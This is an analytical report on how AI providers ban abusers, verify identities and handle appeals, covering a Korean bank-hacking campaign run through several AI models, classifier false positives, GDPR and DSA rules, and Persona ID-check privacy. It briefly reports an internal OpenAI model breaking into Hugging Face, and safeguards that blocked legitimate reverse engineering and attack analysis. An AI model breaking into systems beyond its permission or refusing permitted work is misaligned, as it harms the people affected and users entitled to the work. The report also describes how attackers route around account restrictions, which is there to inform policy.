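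In the letter, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of repeat offenders, prioritising the most dangerous, and to review the thresholds its automated systems use for violence. It also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police. It had already made its referral criteria more flexible, since a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, method and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

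If OpenAI had been better at recognising returning users, it could have closed the second account sooner. A reviewer might also have read the old and new conversations together and reconsidered calling the police. But losing ChatGPT again would have been much less likely to prevent the shooting by itself, because a person can carry out a shooting without a chatbot. A ban can do more to stop a hacker, because it can remove a tool that the attack depends on.

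A firmer ban could have made the danger harder to notice. Someone who can't return to ChatGPT may move to a service that doesn't look for signs of violence, or stop writing about their plans. For this kind of threat, what is done with the warning signs matters more than whether the account is banned.

An earlier referral might not have changed the outcome either. The RCMP said officers had visited the family's home several times in previous years over concerns about the shooter's mental health. A report from OpenAI could have shown police that the risk was growing, or it could have been one more concern without enough evidence for them to act.

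Requiring ID from every user would have made the shooter's second account easier to recognise if she had used her own document both times, but hundreds of millions of other people would also have had to identify themselves. Asking for ID only once an account raises concerns about violence would affect far fewer people. It would also give the provider a name to look for later, unless the person abandoned the account instead of showing ID.

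### One attacker and several models

OpenAI could at least see both accounts in its own systems. In attacks on South Korean financial companies in September and October 2026, the attacker used models from several companies, and outside investigators worked out what had happened.

An attacker targeting South Korean banks ran ARTEX, an open-source penetration-testing program developed in China. ARTEX has no language model of its own, so users connect it to another company's model. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek v4.1-flash, and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 for additional sessions in Claude Code.

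One bank lost data through a service that loan brokers used to check applications, and another through a system for employees' phones. By late October, regulators had confirmed incidents at 16 financial companies, with data on about 100,000 people exposed, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). The same attacker may not have caused all the incidents.

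*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, published by the security company CrowdStrike on 7 October, linked the attacks to one network address. CrowdStrike also found folders on the attacker's servers that anyone could open, containing ARTEX settings and records of Claude Code sessions. In one session, the user asked for help with a security researcher's CV and gave an age of 26, a university and a home town in southern China. CrowdStrike thought these details were probably the attacker's own. A man who answered a telephone number from the report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026).

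It is unclear how much the attacker used Claude in the attacks. CrowdStrike reported that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. But Claude Code can run with other companies' models, so a record of a Claude Code session doesn't prove that Claude wrote the answers. *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) pointed out that the published findings didn't identify the model behind every session. Anthropic did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

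A stricter check at Anthropic would probably have changed very little, whichever model answered. The attacker did most of the work with DeepSeek, which CrowdStrike believed he had reached through a reseller. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so he could have run a copy on a rented computer even if every hosting company had refused him. Grok 4.6 is hosted, so its developer, xAI, could have closed his account, but he had at least two alternatives.

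A check by the reseller could have made more difference. A company that sells access to many models can link all those requests to one customer account, so it could have asked for ID or noticed the repeated attacks on Korean banks. Resellers that help people avoid restrictions have little reason to make these checks unless the developer requires them.

ARTEX's developer tried to restrict the tool after the attacks. He said he would stop releasing new versions and providing support, and the tool's page on the code-sharing site GitHub disappeared, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). People who had already downloaded the code could keep using it.

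Adam Meyers, who leads the CrowdStrike team that investigated, told Moon that AI had enabled a fairly unskilled attacker to do "all of it", including work that used to require a specialist. He also blamed the poor security of the breached systems. Banks that had tested only their central banking systems had left their smaller systems exposed. Better testing of the smaller systems would have worked against this attacker whatever model he used, while account checks at one AI company could only limit his use of that company's models.

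### South Korea's real-name rule

From July 2007, South Korea tried to prevent online abuse by requiring large websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post. Sites usually did this by checking the person's name against their resident registration number, which the state gives every citizen. The rule first covered sites with more than 300,000 daily visitors, and from 2009 those with more than 100,000. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site's operator could identify them.

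The rule was similar to requiring every user of a popular AI model to verify their identity. It should have made abusive users more likely to be caught and given them more to lose, but the measured effect was small. By the Korea Communications Commission's count, abusive comments made up 13.9% of messages in 2007, and that share fell by about 0.9 percentage points the following year, equivalent to removing about one abusive comment in 15.

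This comparison of two years did not include similar websites that the rule didn't cover, so something else could have caused the change or hidden a larger one. However, Daegon Cho and colleagues analysed comments from before and after the rule and found significantly less abusive language overall afterwards. Identification may therefore have reduced abuse somewhat, but it did not come close to ending it.

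One likely reason is that most abusive comments never led to any punishment. Users who had given their real names still had little to fear if the police ignored ordinary insults. Verification increases the risk of punishment only if somebody uses the information. An AI provider that collected every user's passport but reviewed few accounts would have the same problem.

Users could also avoid Korea's user-verification rule by posting elsewhere. Google refused to apply the rule to YouTube's Korean site in 2009 and turned off uploads and comments there, but users could restore them by choosing another country in their settings. Korean websites had to verify their users while foreign competitors did not. Hosted AI models now face similar competition from open-weight models, which have no account checks.

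In July 2011, attackers stole data on about 35 million users of the social network Cyworld and the web portal Nate, both run by SK Communications. South Korea had about 50 million inhabitants at the time. The data included names, phone numbers and encrypted resident registration numbers. South Korea's identity-verification rule wasn't the only cause of the damage, because Korean websites had collected registration numbers before it existed, but it gave them a legal reason to keep doing so.

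Such a breach can also weaken verification itself. If a website accepts a matching name and number as proof of identity, anyone with a stolen pair can register as someone else. The theft then makes false identities easier for abusers to get, while honest users still have to identify themselves. A live selfie protects better against this, but people can't replace their faces after a leak as they might replace a number.

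The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule in August 2012. It accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim, but found no evidence that the rule had meaningfully reduced illegal posts. Users had moved to foreign websites, and foreigners without a registration number had difficulty posting on Korean ones. The court also gave weight to the risk of leaks and the loss of anonymous speech. It noted that investigators could often trace an offender through a network address, and that victims could have a post removed or sue for damages.

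The Korean experience applies only partly to AI. Insults are common and impulsive and usually do limited harm, whereas an AI provider may be trying to prevent a few rare and serious attacks. Even a reduction of one in 15, which is disappointing for abusive comments, could be very valuable for biological attacks. The court's objection about breadth still applies, because nearly everyone who had to identify themselves had done nothing wrong. That is a good argument for requiring identification only for capabilities that could cause such attacks.

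### Estimating the abuse that nobody reports

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is encouraging because Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, and an absence of known misuse is what we would expect if gating worked.

There are other explanations. Fable 5 was generally available for only about two of the nine months in the report, which left less time to abuse it and to discover the abuse. It was also open to ordinary customers, so its stricter filters may have prevented more abuse than checks on users did. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, and they don't represent all misuse of Claude, so they can't be used to calculate how often people abuse each model.

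The cases in this section are also a selected sample, because companies report the abusers they catch and journalists cover attacks that cause visible damage. The sample leaves out people who gave up at an ID check and people who passed it and were never caught. Without the total number of attempts, 50 known abusers could be half of 100 attempts or 5% of 1,000, and a provider in the first situation would have a far better record.

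A provider could estimate how many abusers it misses by comparing its own findings with those of outside investigators. Suppose it has caught 200 abusers, and security companies working separately identify 50 on its service. If 20 of those 50 were already among the 200, the provider seems to catch about 40% of abusers, which implies a total of about 500. That total will be too low if careless abusers are easier for both sides to find. The Korean attacker, who left his files open to the public, was probably easier to find than most.

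That calculation would measure detection, but not whether verification deters anyone. To measure deterrence, a provider needs to compare similar users with and without verification. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic made this comparison in its account of these cases, and the Korean regulator's figures have no control group.

OpenAI could use its 2025 rollout to test whether verification reduces abuse, because only developers in the lower usage tiers had to verify before using certain models. Customers in the higher tiers have also spent more, so a fairer test would compare abuse by accounts just above and just below the boundary, before and after the requirement began.

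A randomised trial would give clearer results. The provider could ask a random half of its new customers to verify, while monitoring all of them in the same way. If one customer in 10,000 is an abuser and verification halves that share, the provider would need about 470,000 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the monitoring caught every abuser, it would find about 47 in the unverified group and 24 in the verified group. The large AI companies have enough users for such a trial, but a small one may not.

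Even with this trial, the provider could be misled if verified abusers were more careful and so triggered fewer flags. It also couldn't track people who switched to another company's model. For fraud or spam, the provider could check whether victims' complaints changed, since these don't depend on its own monitoring.

A provider could test its checks by paying people to get past them. A trial isn't practical, because attempts at biological attacks are too rare and no responsible provider would remove protections from half its users. One group of testers might try to get a verified account under a false company name, and another might try to return after a ban. Recording how long each attempt took and how much it cost would let the provider estimate directly what it takes to get a new identity, which it otherwise has to guess.

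## How many legitimate users are caught, and how are errors put right?

Paying testers to get past a check can show how many abusers it misses, but not how many honest people it stops.

### How rare abuse leads to wrong bans

A check's precision, the share of flagged users who are abusers, depends on the base rate of abuse (b), the check's recall (r) and its false positive rate (f), which is the share of honest users whom it flags by mistake:

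precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the flagged abusers as a share of all users, and the denominator is everyone flagged.

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 (1 in 10,000) belong to abusers. Its check flags 90% of the abusers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It therefore flags 9,000 abusers' accounts and about 100,000 legitimate ones, a precision of about 8%. If the provider banned every flagged account, about 11 of every 12 bans would be wrong.

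An independent review that upheld the flag for 90% of flagged abusers and 1% of flagged legitimate users would leave 8,100 abusers and about 1,000 legitimate users flagged, raising precision to 89%. It would also clear 900 abusers, in addition to the 1,000 the check missed. At ten minutes per case, reviewing all 109,000 cases would take about ten full-time employees a year.

A provider can only estimate the base rate. With the same check and the same review, precision changes with it as follows:

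| Abusers among all users | Precision of the check | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 45% |

If a provider relied on the middle row but the bottom row was true, more than half its bans would be wrong, though it would think only one in nine was.

### Why a second look may repeat the mistake

The 89% figure assumes that the review's mistakes are independent of the check's. But reviewers usually read the same conversation under the same policy, so whatever misled the classifier may mislead them too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on their context, such as translating text, changing code or building a website. Without that context, a reviewer can't tell whether the request is innocent by reading it more carefully.

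Suppose that 10,000 of the 100,000 wrongly flagged users do work that closely resembles an attack, and that reviewers uphold the flag for 30% of them but still for only 1% of the other 90,000. The provider then bans 3,900 legitimate users along with the 8,100 abusers, so about a third of its bans are wrong. Of the 3,900 legitimate users banned, 3,000 do work that closely resembles an attack.

Reviewers also have reasons to be strict, because an attack by someone they cleared may become news, while few people hear about a wrongly banned engineer. A review is more independent when it uses evidence the classifier didn't have, such as a contract to test a system or proof that the user owns the device. Often only the user can supply this evidence, so asking for it before a ban may prevent more errors than adding another reviewer.

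### What the companies report

Anthropic publishes figures on its bans and appeals for each half-year. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
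| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) gives the counts for 2024, and its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives those for early 2025. Anthropic reported the 1.45 million bans in January 2026. The number of appeals for that period comes from *Public Data. Public Sources*, a collection of company disclosures by the campaign site No AI Lockout.

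Reversals have grown faster than appeals. Anthropic overturned 1,500 bans in late 2024, about 4% of the number of appeals, and 1,700 in late 2025, about 3%. In the first half of 2026 it overturned 42,000, or 11%. Its bans may have become less accurate, or its reviewers may have become better at spotting mistakes.

The 42,000 reversals equal 0.4% of the bans in the same period, though some may concern earlier bans. The percentage may also be misleading because the total covers every kind of ban, including those for signing up from an unsupported country. If software had created 11 million of the banned accounts in bulk, the reversals would equal about a tenth of the remaining 400,000 bans. Anthropic could clear this up by publishing separate figures for each reason for banning.

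OpenAI does not seem to publish a comparable count across its products. According to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI has issued transparency reports under EU law that treat ChatGPT as a search engine.

OpenAI has admitted some mistakes without giving numbers. On 5 June 2026, it announced that a fault had caused it to wrongly suspend some accounts, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's status notices. Less than three hours after the first notice, OpenAI reported that it had restored those accounts and emailed their owners, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026).

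In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who had received a ban email that same day said their appeal had been rejected automatically. The account held years of their work. A member of OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again but could not say how long a review would take. The ban may have been unrelated to the fault, but the customer had no way to find out.

### Why few reversals don't mean few errors

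A provider reverses a wrong ban only if the user appeals and the reviewer recognises the mistake. If every reversal corrects a real error, the total number of wrong bans is:

wrong bans = reversals / (share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed)

Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, but its figures are compatible with very different numbers of wrong bans, depending on how many wrongly banned users appealed and how many of their appeals succeeded. If 90% appealed and 90% of those appeals succeeded, there would be about 52,000 wrong bans. If 40% appealed and half of those appeals succeeded, there would be 210,000. If only 10% appealed and half succeeded, there would be 840,000, or 7% of all bans.

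Many banned users have little reason to appeal. Someone who used a free account to plan meals can easily switch to another chatbot. Others may never see the notice, may not write well in the language of the form, or may assume that nobody will read their appeal. Abusers can also appeal, and some of the 42,000 reversals may have restored accounts that were rightly banned.

Appeals repeat errors for much the same reasons as reviews before a ban. A second reviewer who sees the flagged text and the first decision, but not the user's evidence, has little new information and may repeat a mistake that was easy to make. The provider will then count the wrongful ban as correct.

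A random audit would give a better estimate. The provider could draw 1,000 bans at random, including ones that nobody appealed, and give them to experienced reviewers who don't know the original decision. If they judged 20 of the bans wrong, the error rate would be about 2%, give or take one percentage point. The reviewers could still repeat the original mistakes, so for a smaller group of cases they should also contact the users and ask for evidence.

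### A security researcher and his television

Security work is especially likely to be wrongly flagged. In October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher, known online as log4j, who had used its coding tool Codex on a Samsung television. He was reverse engineering the television, that is, studying its software to work out how it functioned. *Reverse Engineer Anything* (Koebler, 2026) reports that many people had recently taken up this hobby with AI, installing new software on their televisions or reviving gadgets that the makers had abandoned.

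The researcher described the project publicly on 21 October. He said that OpenAI told him two days later that it had closed his account for "cyber abuse", which cost him about $500 in credit. He also said that he had worked only on his own device and had never used OpenAI's models to look for vulnerabilities or write exploits. Outsiders can't check his conversations with Codex.

Three days after the ban, OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni replied to wider complaints. He wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that it was fixing the problem. According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), the researcher posted a screenshot on 3 November of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" his account. OpenAI restored his access after he had been locked out for 11 days. The email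 did not mention reverse engineering or any change in policy.

Koebler suspected that AI companies were protecting other large companies from customers who wanted control of their own devices. In OpenAI's case, the apology and Gogineni's reply fit better with a classifier that failed to distinguish hobbyists from attackers, though users lose the same access whether a block is deliberate or accidental.

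Other Codex users reported similar problems. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) reports that one user said on 12 October that he had lost a four-year-old account, and that another received a warning after a security review of his own code. Claude users reported refusals but no bans. Matt Brown, a professional security tester, responded by buying hardware to run models himself. He had recently used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor. A false positive can therefore move legitimate work to models that no provider monitors, and a ban can move an abuser to them in the same way.

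### Who else is most exposed

Safeguards can block a victim who is trying to investigate an attack. 凤凰网 reports that after an internal OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, the company tried to analyse the attack with Claude. Claude's safeguards treated the attack logs as an attack and blocked many of the requests. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and reconstructed about 17,000 of the intruder's actions.

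People who only read about security work may also trigger a flag. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a recruiter described losing an account after pasting in candidates' CVs. The candidates were applying for jobs in authorised security testing, so their CVs contained phrases such as "exploit development". OpenAI refused the recruiter's appeal with what looked like a standard reply and said it would consider no further appeals. After the forum post, a support employee took up the case privately.

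Biologists who ask about dangerous organisms face a similar problem, and precision is probably lower in their field. People who would attempt a biological attack are surely much rarer than people who would attempt fraud or hacking. If they were one in a million users, a check as accurate as the one in the first example would flag 90 of them and about 100,000 others. That is a precision of 0.09%, which may be enough to justify refusing an answer when the possible harm is enormous, but not banning the person who asked.

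People who share an account can lose access because of what another user does. A login shared by a family or small team may also look stolen to the provider, because requests arrive from several devices and places. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (November 2026) described unverified complaints from people who had lost accounts, including shared team accounts. Most said they had received no email, and some could no longer reach their saved chats.

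Some of these closures may not be mistakes, since OpenAI lists inappropriate sharing of accounts or API keys among its reasons for deactivation. But sharing a login to save money is very different from reselling access to thousands of strangers, and the same penalty is hard to defend for both.

### How users can appeal

A user banned by Anthropic has to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Anthropic warns that replies are taking longer than normal and sets no deadline. It handles warnings separately, by email, so a user can dispute a warning before it contributes to a ban.

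Anthropic has also described its ID checks as a kind of appeal. In June 2026, Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar wrote that the checks applied to a small group of users whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and let them contest the flag, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic doubles down on safety with Claude ID checks*. But the company's written policy also allows checks for fraud prevention, security investigations and "routine platform integrity checks".

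An ID can settle a dispute when an adult has been mistaken for a child, or a customer for someone else with the same name. But a user flagged for a request about malware could pass the ID check and remain under suspicion, because an ID can't show that the request was legitimate. The check can also create a new problem, as the complaints from Russian passport holders suggest. If the user appeals a later ban, Anthropic can look at the ID records held by Persona, the company that runs the check.

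OpenAI asks users to appeal through a link in the email that announces the ban. Anyone who can't open that email can use a web form, and anyone who never received one can contact support by chat. The user gives their account and organisation IDs and any useful context. OpenAI also sets no deadline for its response, promising only to respond "as promptly as possible".

A successful appeal may not restore access. In *Account Deactivated*, a forum user reported that OpenAI had called their deactivation an error and promised to restore the account, but had never done so.

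A failed identity or business check is harder to dispute, because OpenAI offers no manual override or further explanation. Applicants who fail keep the access they already have, so the policy is more reasonable for someone seeking an extra feature than for someone who must pass the check to keep an account. Given how often identity checks reject genuine people, a provider that allows no override knowingly leaves some of its mistakes uncorrected.

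### The right to human review in Europe

European data protection law gives some banned users more protection than the companies' own procedures do. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that companies make solely by automated means, if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The GDPR also covers American companies that offer services to people in the EU.

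A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A provider that bans millions of accounts could argue that it can't run its service without automation, but it would still have to give these safeguards to anyone a ban significantly affects.

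Whether a ban is significant enough for Article 22 to apply probably depends on the user. A freelance programmer who loses a tool needed for paid work has a good argument, while someone who loses a free account used for recipes has a weak one. Article 22 protects only natural persons, so a company can't invoke it.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended the rule to scores in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A woman had asked SCHUFA to explain her score after a lender turned her down. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it made no decision because it only supplied the score, and the lender chose how to use it.

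The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. Otherwise, the lender could say it didn't know how the score worked, the agency could say it hadn't decided anything, and the customer would get no explanation from either.

An AI provider could divide a decision in the same way, by automatically rejecting everyone whose fraud score from an identity-checking company is above a certain level. The SCHUFA judgment suggests that the identity-checking company would then also have duties under Article 22. A provider that calculates the risk score itself and automatically bans people above a threshold falls under the article even without that judgment.

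Adding an employee who approves every ban does not avoid the rule. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. It found that the decisions still counted as automated because Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in them. A reviewer needs the time, information and authority to reach a different decision.

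The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of these decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month phone contract was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data. The court said a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

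### Which AI services does the Digital Services Act cover?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has more detailed rules about bans, but they are meant for services that store and spread what users post. When a hosting service, which stores information for its users, closes an account over illegal content or content that breaks its terms, it must tell the user the facts it relied on, the rule concerned, whether it used automation, and how to challenge the decision.

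Online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, have further duties unless they are small companies. They must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and may not decide them by automated means alone. A user can then go to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. Platforms must also suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content, but only after a warning and for a reasonable period. They must consider how serious and frequent the conduct was and, where possible, what the person intended.

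A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit these definitions well. The provider may store it for the user, which resembles hosting, but nobody else sees it. A chat that the user publishes through a shared link is much closer to a post on a platform. The researcher with the television was studying files in private, so the platform rules probably would not have helped him even if he lived in the EU.

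On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By January 2027, OpenAI must assess and reduce certain risks, including those to fundamental rights. But the designation does not by itself give banned ChatGPT users a right to be given reasons or have their complaints heard, because the DSA places those duties on hosting services and platforms.

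The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would have brought content moderation duties. It might also have protected OpenAI from liability for ChatGPT's answers by treating them like material that users had uploaded. The label might have given banned users a complaints procedure but made it harder for people harmed by an answer to sue.

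It is unclear whether the designation covers the ordinary chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that many ChatGPT conversations don't search the web, but they see an argument for including the chat function in OpenAI's risk assessment as a system related to search. The designation also lets approved researchers request data about the risks covered by that assessment. A researcher who could show that wrongful bans threatened fundamental rights might obtain better evidence about those bans than either company now publishes.

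Anthropic also considers that the DSA covers only part of its service, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is limited to "some aspects" of Claude.ai. The report mentions that Anthropic's search supplier blocks illegal web addresses, which suggests that web search is one of the features covered. The GDPR is therefore a safer basis than the DSA for a complaint about a ban over an ordinary conversation.

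### American law

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. A private company can usually close an account under its contract without giving a reason or offering an appeal. The constitutional right to free speech restricts the government rather than OpenAI or Anthropic. Section 230, a federal law, also protects online services that in good faith block material they consider objectionable, although its application to AI models is largely untested.

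American law requires reasons for a refusal in some fields. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. A company that turns someone down because of a credit agency's report must tell them and name the agency, which lets them correct the report. California's new rules on automated decisions, due to apply from January 2027, cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care, but not access to software in general.

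As a result, if the same classifier banned a programmer in Lyon and another in Dallas, only the one in Lyon could demand that a person review the case. The one in Dallas could still sue for discrimination or breach of contract, but would have to prove the claim, perhaps without knowing why the provider closed the account. A provider could avoid this difference by offering everyone the European procedure. It already needs the staff and software for its European users, though it would need more reviewers.

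### Explaining a ban without teaching abusers

Reasons help honest users correct mistakes. The recruiter could explain the CVs only because OpenAI had named "cyber abuse" as the ground, and had to guess which text had caused the flag. But an abuser who learns that a shared payment card linked two accounts will use another card next time. The risk depends on what the provider reveals:

| Information | Value to an honest user | Value to an abuser |
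|---|---|---|
| The rule that the user seems to have broken | Shows what to address in an appeal | Little, since most abusers know what they did |
| The date and product concerned | Helps find the conversation or discover a thief | Shows which attempt the provider noticed |
| The type of evidence, such as content, payment or location | Shows what proof would help | Shows which precaution failed |
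| The exact signal or threshold | Sometimes needed to rebut a false link | Shows how to avoid detection |

A provider can normally tell an affected user the rule, the date and the product involved. An abuser with many accounts may learn something from the dates, but could learn much the same by noticing when each account stops working. Deciding whether to disclose the type of evidence is harder. It is usually safe to tell someone that the provider doubts their age, but riskier to tell a suspected reseller that the provider identified them from their payments.

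The provider can show the exact signal to a reviewer instead of the user. For a permanent ban, the reviewer should work outside the team that imposed it and be able to overrule that team. If the provider believes two accounts share a device, the reviewer could, for example, ask whether the user bought any equipment second-hand, without revealing what matched. This is less fair than showing the user everything, but it gives them some chance to rebut a false link.

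A large provider could afford to have a person review each appeal. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and reviewing them at ten minutes each would have taken about 75 full-time staff. Reviewing all 11.4 million bans at the same rate would have taken more than 2,000. Automating the original bans is therefore easier to excuse than automating the answers to appeals.

A more generous appeals process would also attract abusers. Someone with 1,000 banned accounts could have software write an appeal for each, and if reviewers wrongly granted 5% of them, 50 accounts would be restored. The provider could combine appeals from linked accounts into one case, or ask for an ID when it suspects this tactic. It should not require an ID for every appeal, because some people are appealing a failed identity check.

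A deadline matters because a user can lose a job or a client while waiting. If each of the 42,000 people whose bans Anthropic reversed had waited 11 days, like the researcher with the television, they would have lost 462,000 days of access in total. A provider could promise a decision within a week and restore basic features if it missed that deadline, except where it suspected a serious danger. This would give it a reason to hire enough reviewers.

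In the meantime, users should be able to access their stored work, unless the material is illegal or a thief may control the account. They should also get back unused credit, such as the researcher's $500, unless the provider suspects the payment was fraudulent.

A provider that reverses a ban should also remove the mistaken flags from every linked account and use the case to correct the classifier, so that other hobbyists don't have to appeal. OpenAI's email assured the researcher that he could keep using its services without interruption, but if the old flags stay in his risk history and the classifier has not changed, his next session with the television could get him banned again.

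## What do these measures cost in privacy and user trust?

To recognise a banned user or correct a mistaken flag, a provider has to keep records about people, most of whom have done nothing wrong. The records include their conversations, as well as passport copies and face scans, which an outside company usually holds.

### Where a passport photo goes

OpenAI and Anthropic both send applicants to Persona for the ID check. According to Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy*, the check can collect much more than a document and a selfie. Persona scans the face's geometry, for which it asks consent. It may also gather former names and addresses, marital status, a Social Security number, social media posts, details of a phone account and a rough location. It can compare these with records from credit bureaus, utility companies and phone networks. Not every check uses all of this, but neither AI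 company's help page lists what its check uses.

Under data protection law, Anthropic is the controller, meaning it decides how the data are used and for how long. Persona is the processor and follows Anthropic's instructions. The ID and selfie stay on Persona's systems, where Anthropic's staff can open them when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic promises not to train models on them and to collect only the minimum needed.

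OpenAI explains which documents it accepts but not who holds them or for how long. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer pointed out that Persona's software lets the companies that use it retrieve an applicant's government ID. A company may therefore be able to fetch passports it doesn't store itself, though the thread doesn't show that OpenAI does this.

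Persona destroys face scans when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona, depending on the customer's instructions and any legal duty to keep them. It follows the customer's instructions for all other data, including the picture of the passport, and its policy sets no maximum. Only the AI company can therefore tell users how long the picture of their ID will be kept. Anthropic's spokesperson did not say when these pictures are deleted, according to the Miami Herald. The gaming platform Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes images immediately.

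The longer a provider keeps ID documents, the more a thief could take at once. A provider that checks a million people a year holds about three million IDs at any time if it keeps each one for three years, but about 19,000 if it keeps each one for seven days.

Deleting the picture of an identity document immediately would make appeals harder to review and returning users harder to recognise, but a provider could keep just a hash of the document number, as developers do with email addresses for safety identifiers. The hash would match if a banned user presented the same document again, but usually not if they had renewed their passport, since the number usually changes. The hash needs a secret key, because a nine-digit passport number has only a billion possible values and a thief could try them all.

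### Who can demand the data?

Courts can compel disclosure of these records. Persona stores data mainly in the United States and Germany, and its notice to Illinois residents allows it to disclose face scans in response to a warrant or subpoena.

Anthropic promises to share identity data outside its fraud prevention partners only when the law requires it, but its general privacy policy allows broader disclosure. According to ConductAtlas, which published the old and new texts side by side, the version in force since 8 July 2026 lets Anthropic give personal data to authorities and others if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm, addressing fraud and enforcing its terms. The previous version already allowed disclosure to assist investigations, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Users still can't tell whether the promise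 or the general policy applies to a passport photo.

Illinois gives people one of the stronger legal claims over face scans. Its law imposes penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation on companies that collect scans without proper consent, and Facebook settled a case under it for $650 million in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. That settlement was large because many users sued together. Few people would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000 alone, but Persona's policy requires US residents to waive class actions, including over face scans, and extends the waiver to some disputes with its clients.

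A developer in *OpenAI Non-Announcement* argued that the check also breaks an Oregon law on swiping driving licences. That law limits private companies' use of devices to read a licence's magnetic strip or barcode, and it is unclear whether the law covers a photo that the holder takes at home.

### The Discord breach and Persona's exposed code

In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed users' government IDs through a supplier. Discord said about 70,000 users may have had ID photos exposed, while the hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

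The supplier, 5CA, worked on customer support and reviewed disputes about age. The breach affected only people who had contacted Discord's support or safety teams, so the exposed IDs came from the support process. AI providers have a similar weak point. A developer who couldn't pass Persona's check sent several IDs to OpenAI's support team, where the access and deletion rules may differ from those in the verification system. A provider that wants people to contest its decisions should give them a way to send documents that is at least as secure as the original check.

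Persona had no part in that breach, but in February 2026 security researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files, totalling 53 megabytes, on a publicly accessible server, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. The files contained code for Persona's web pages, not anyone's documents. They described 269 distinct checks, including facial recognition against watchlists and searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage.

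In *Post-incident review*, Persona's director of security, Harris (2026), explained that an engineer had set up a test server on 4 February without disabling files that make the code easy to read. Persona shut the server down on 16 February, 24 minutes after its security team heard of the researchers' post. Harris reported that no customer data was exposed and that every browser already downloads the same code in a less readable form. He blamed an unclear policy and said Persona would now block such files everywhere.

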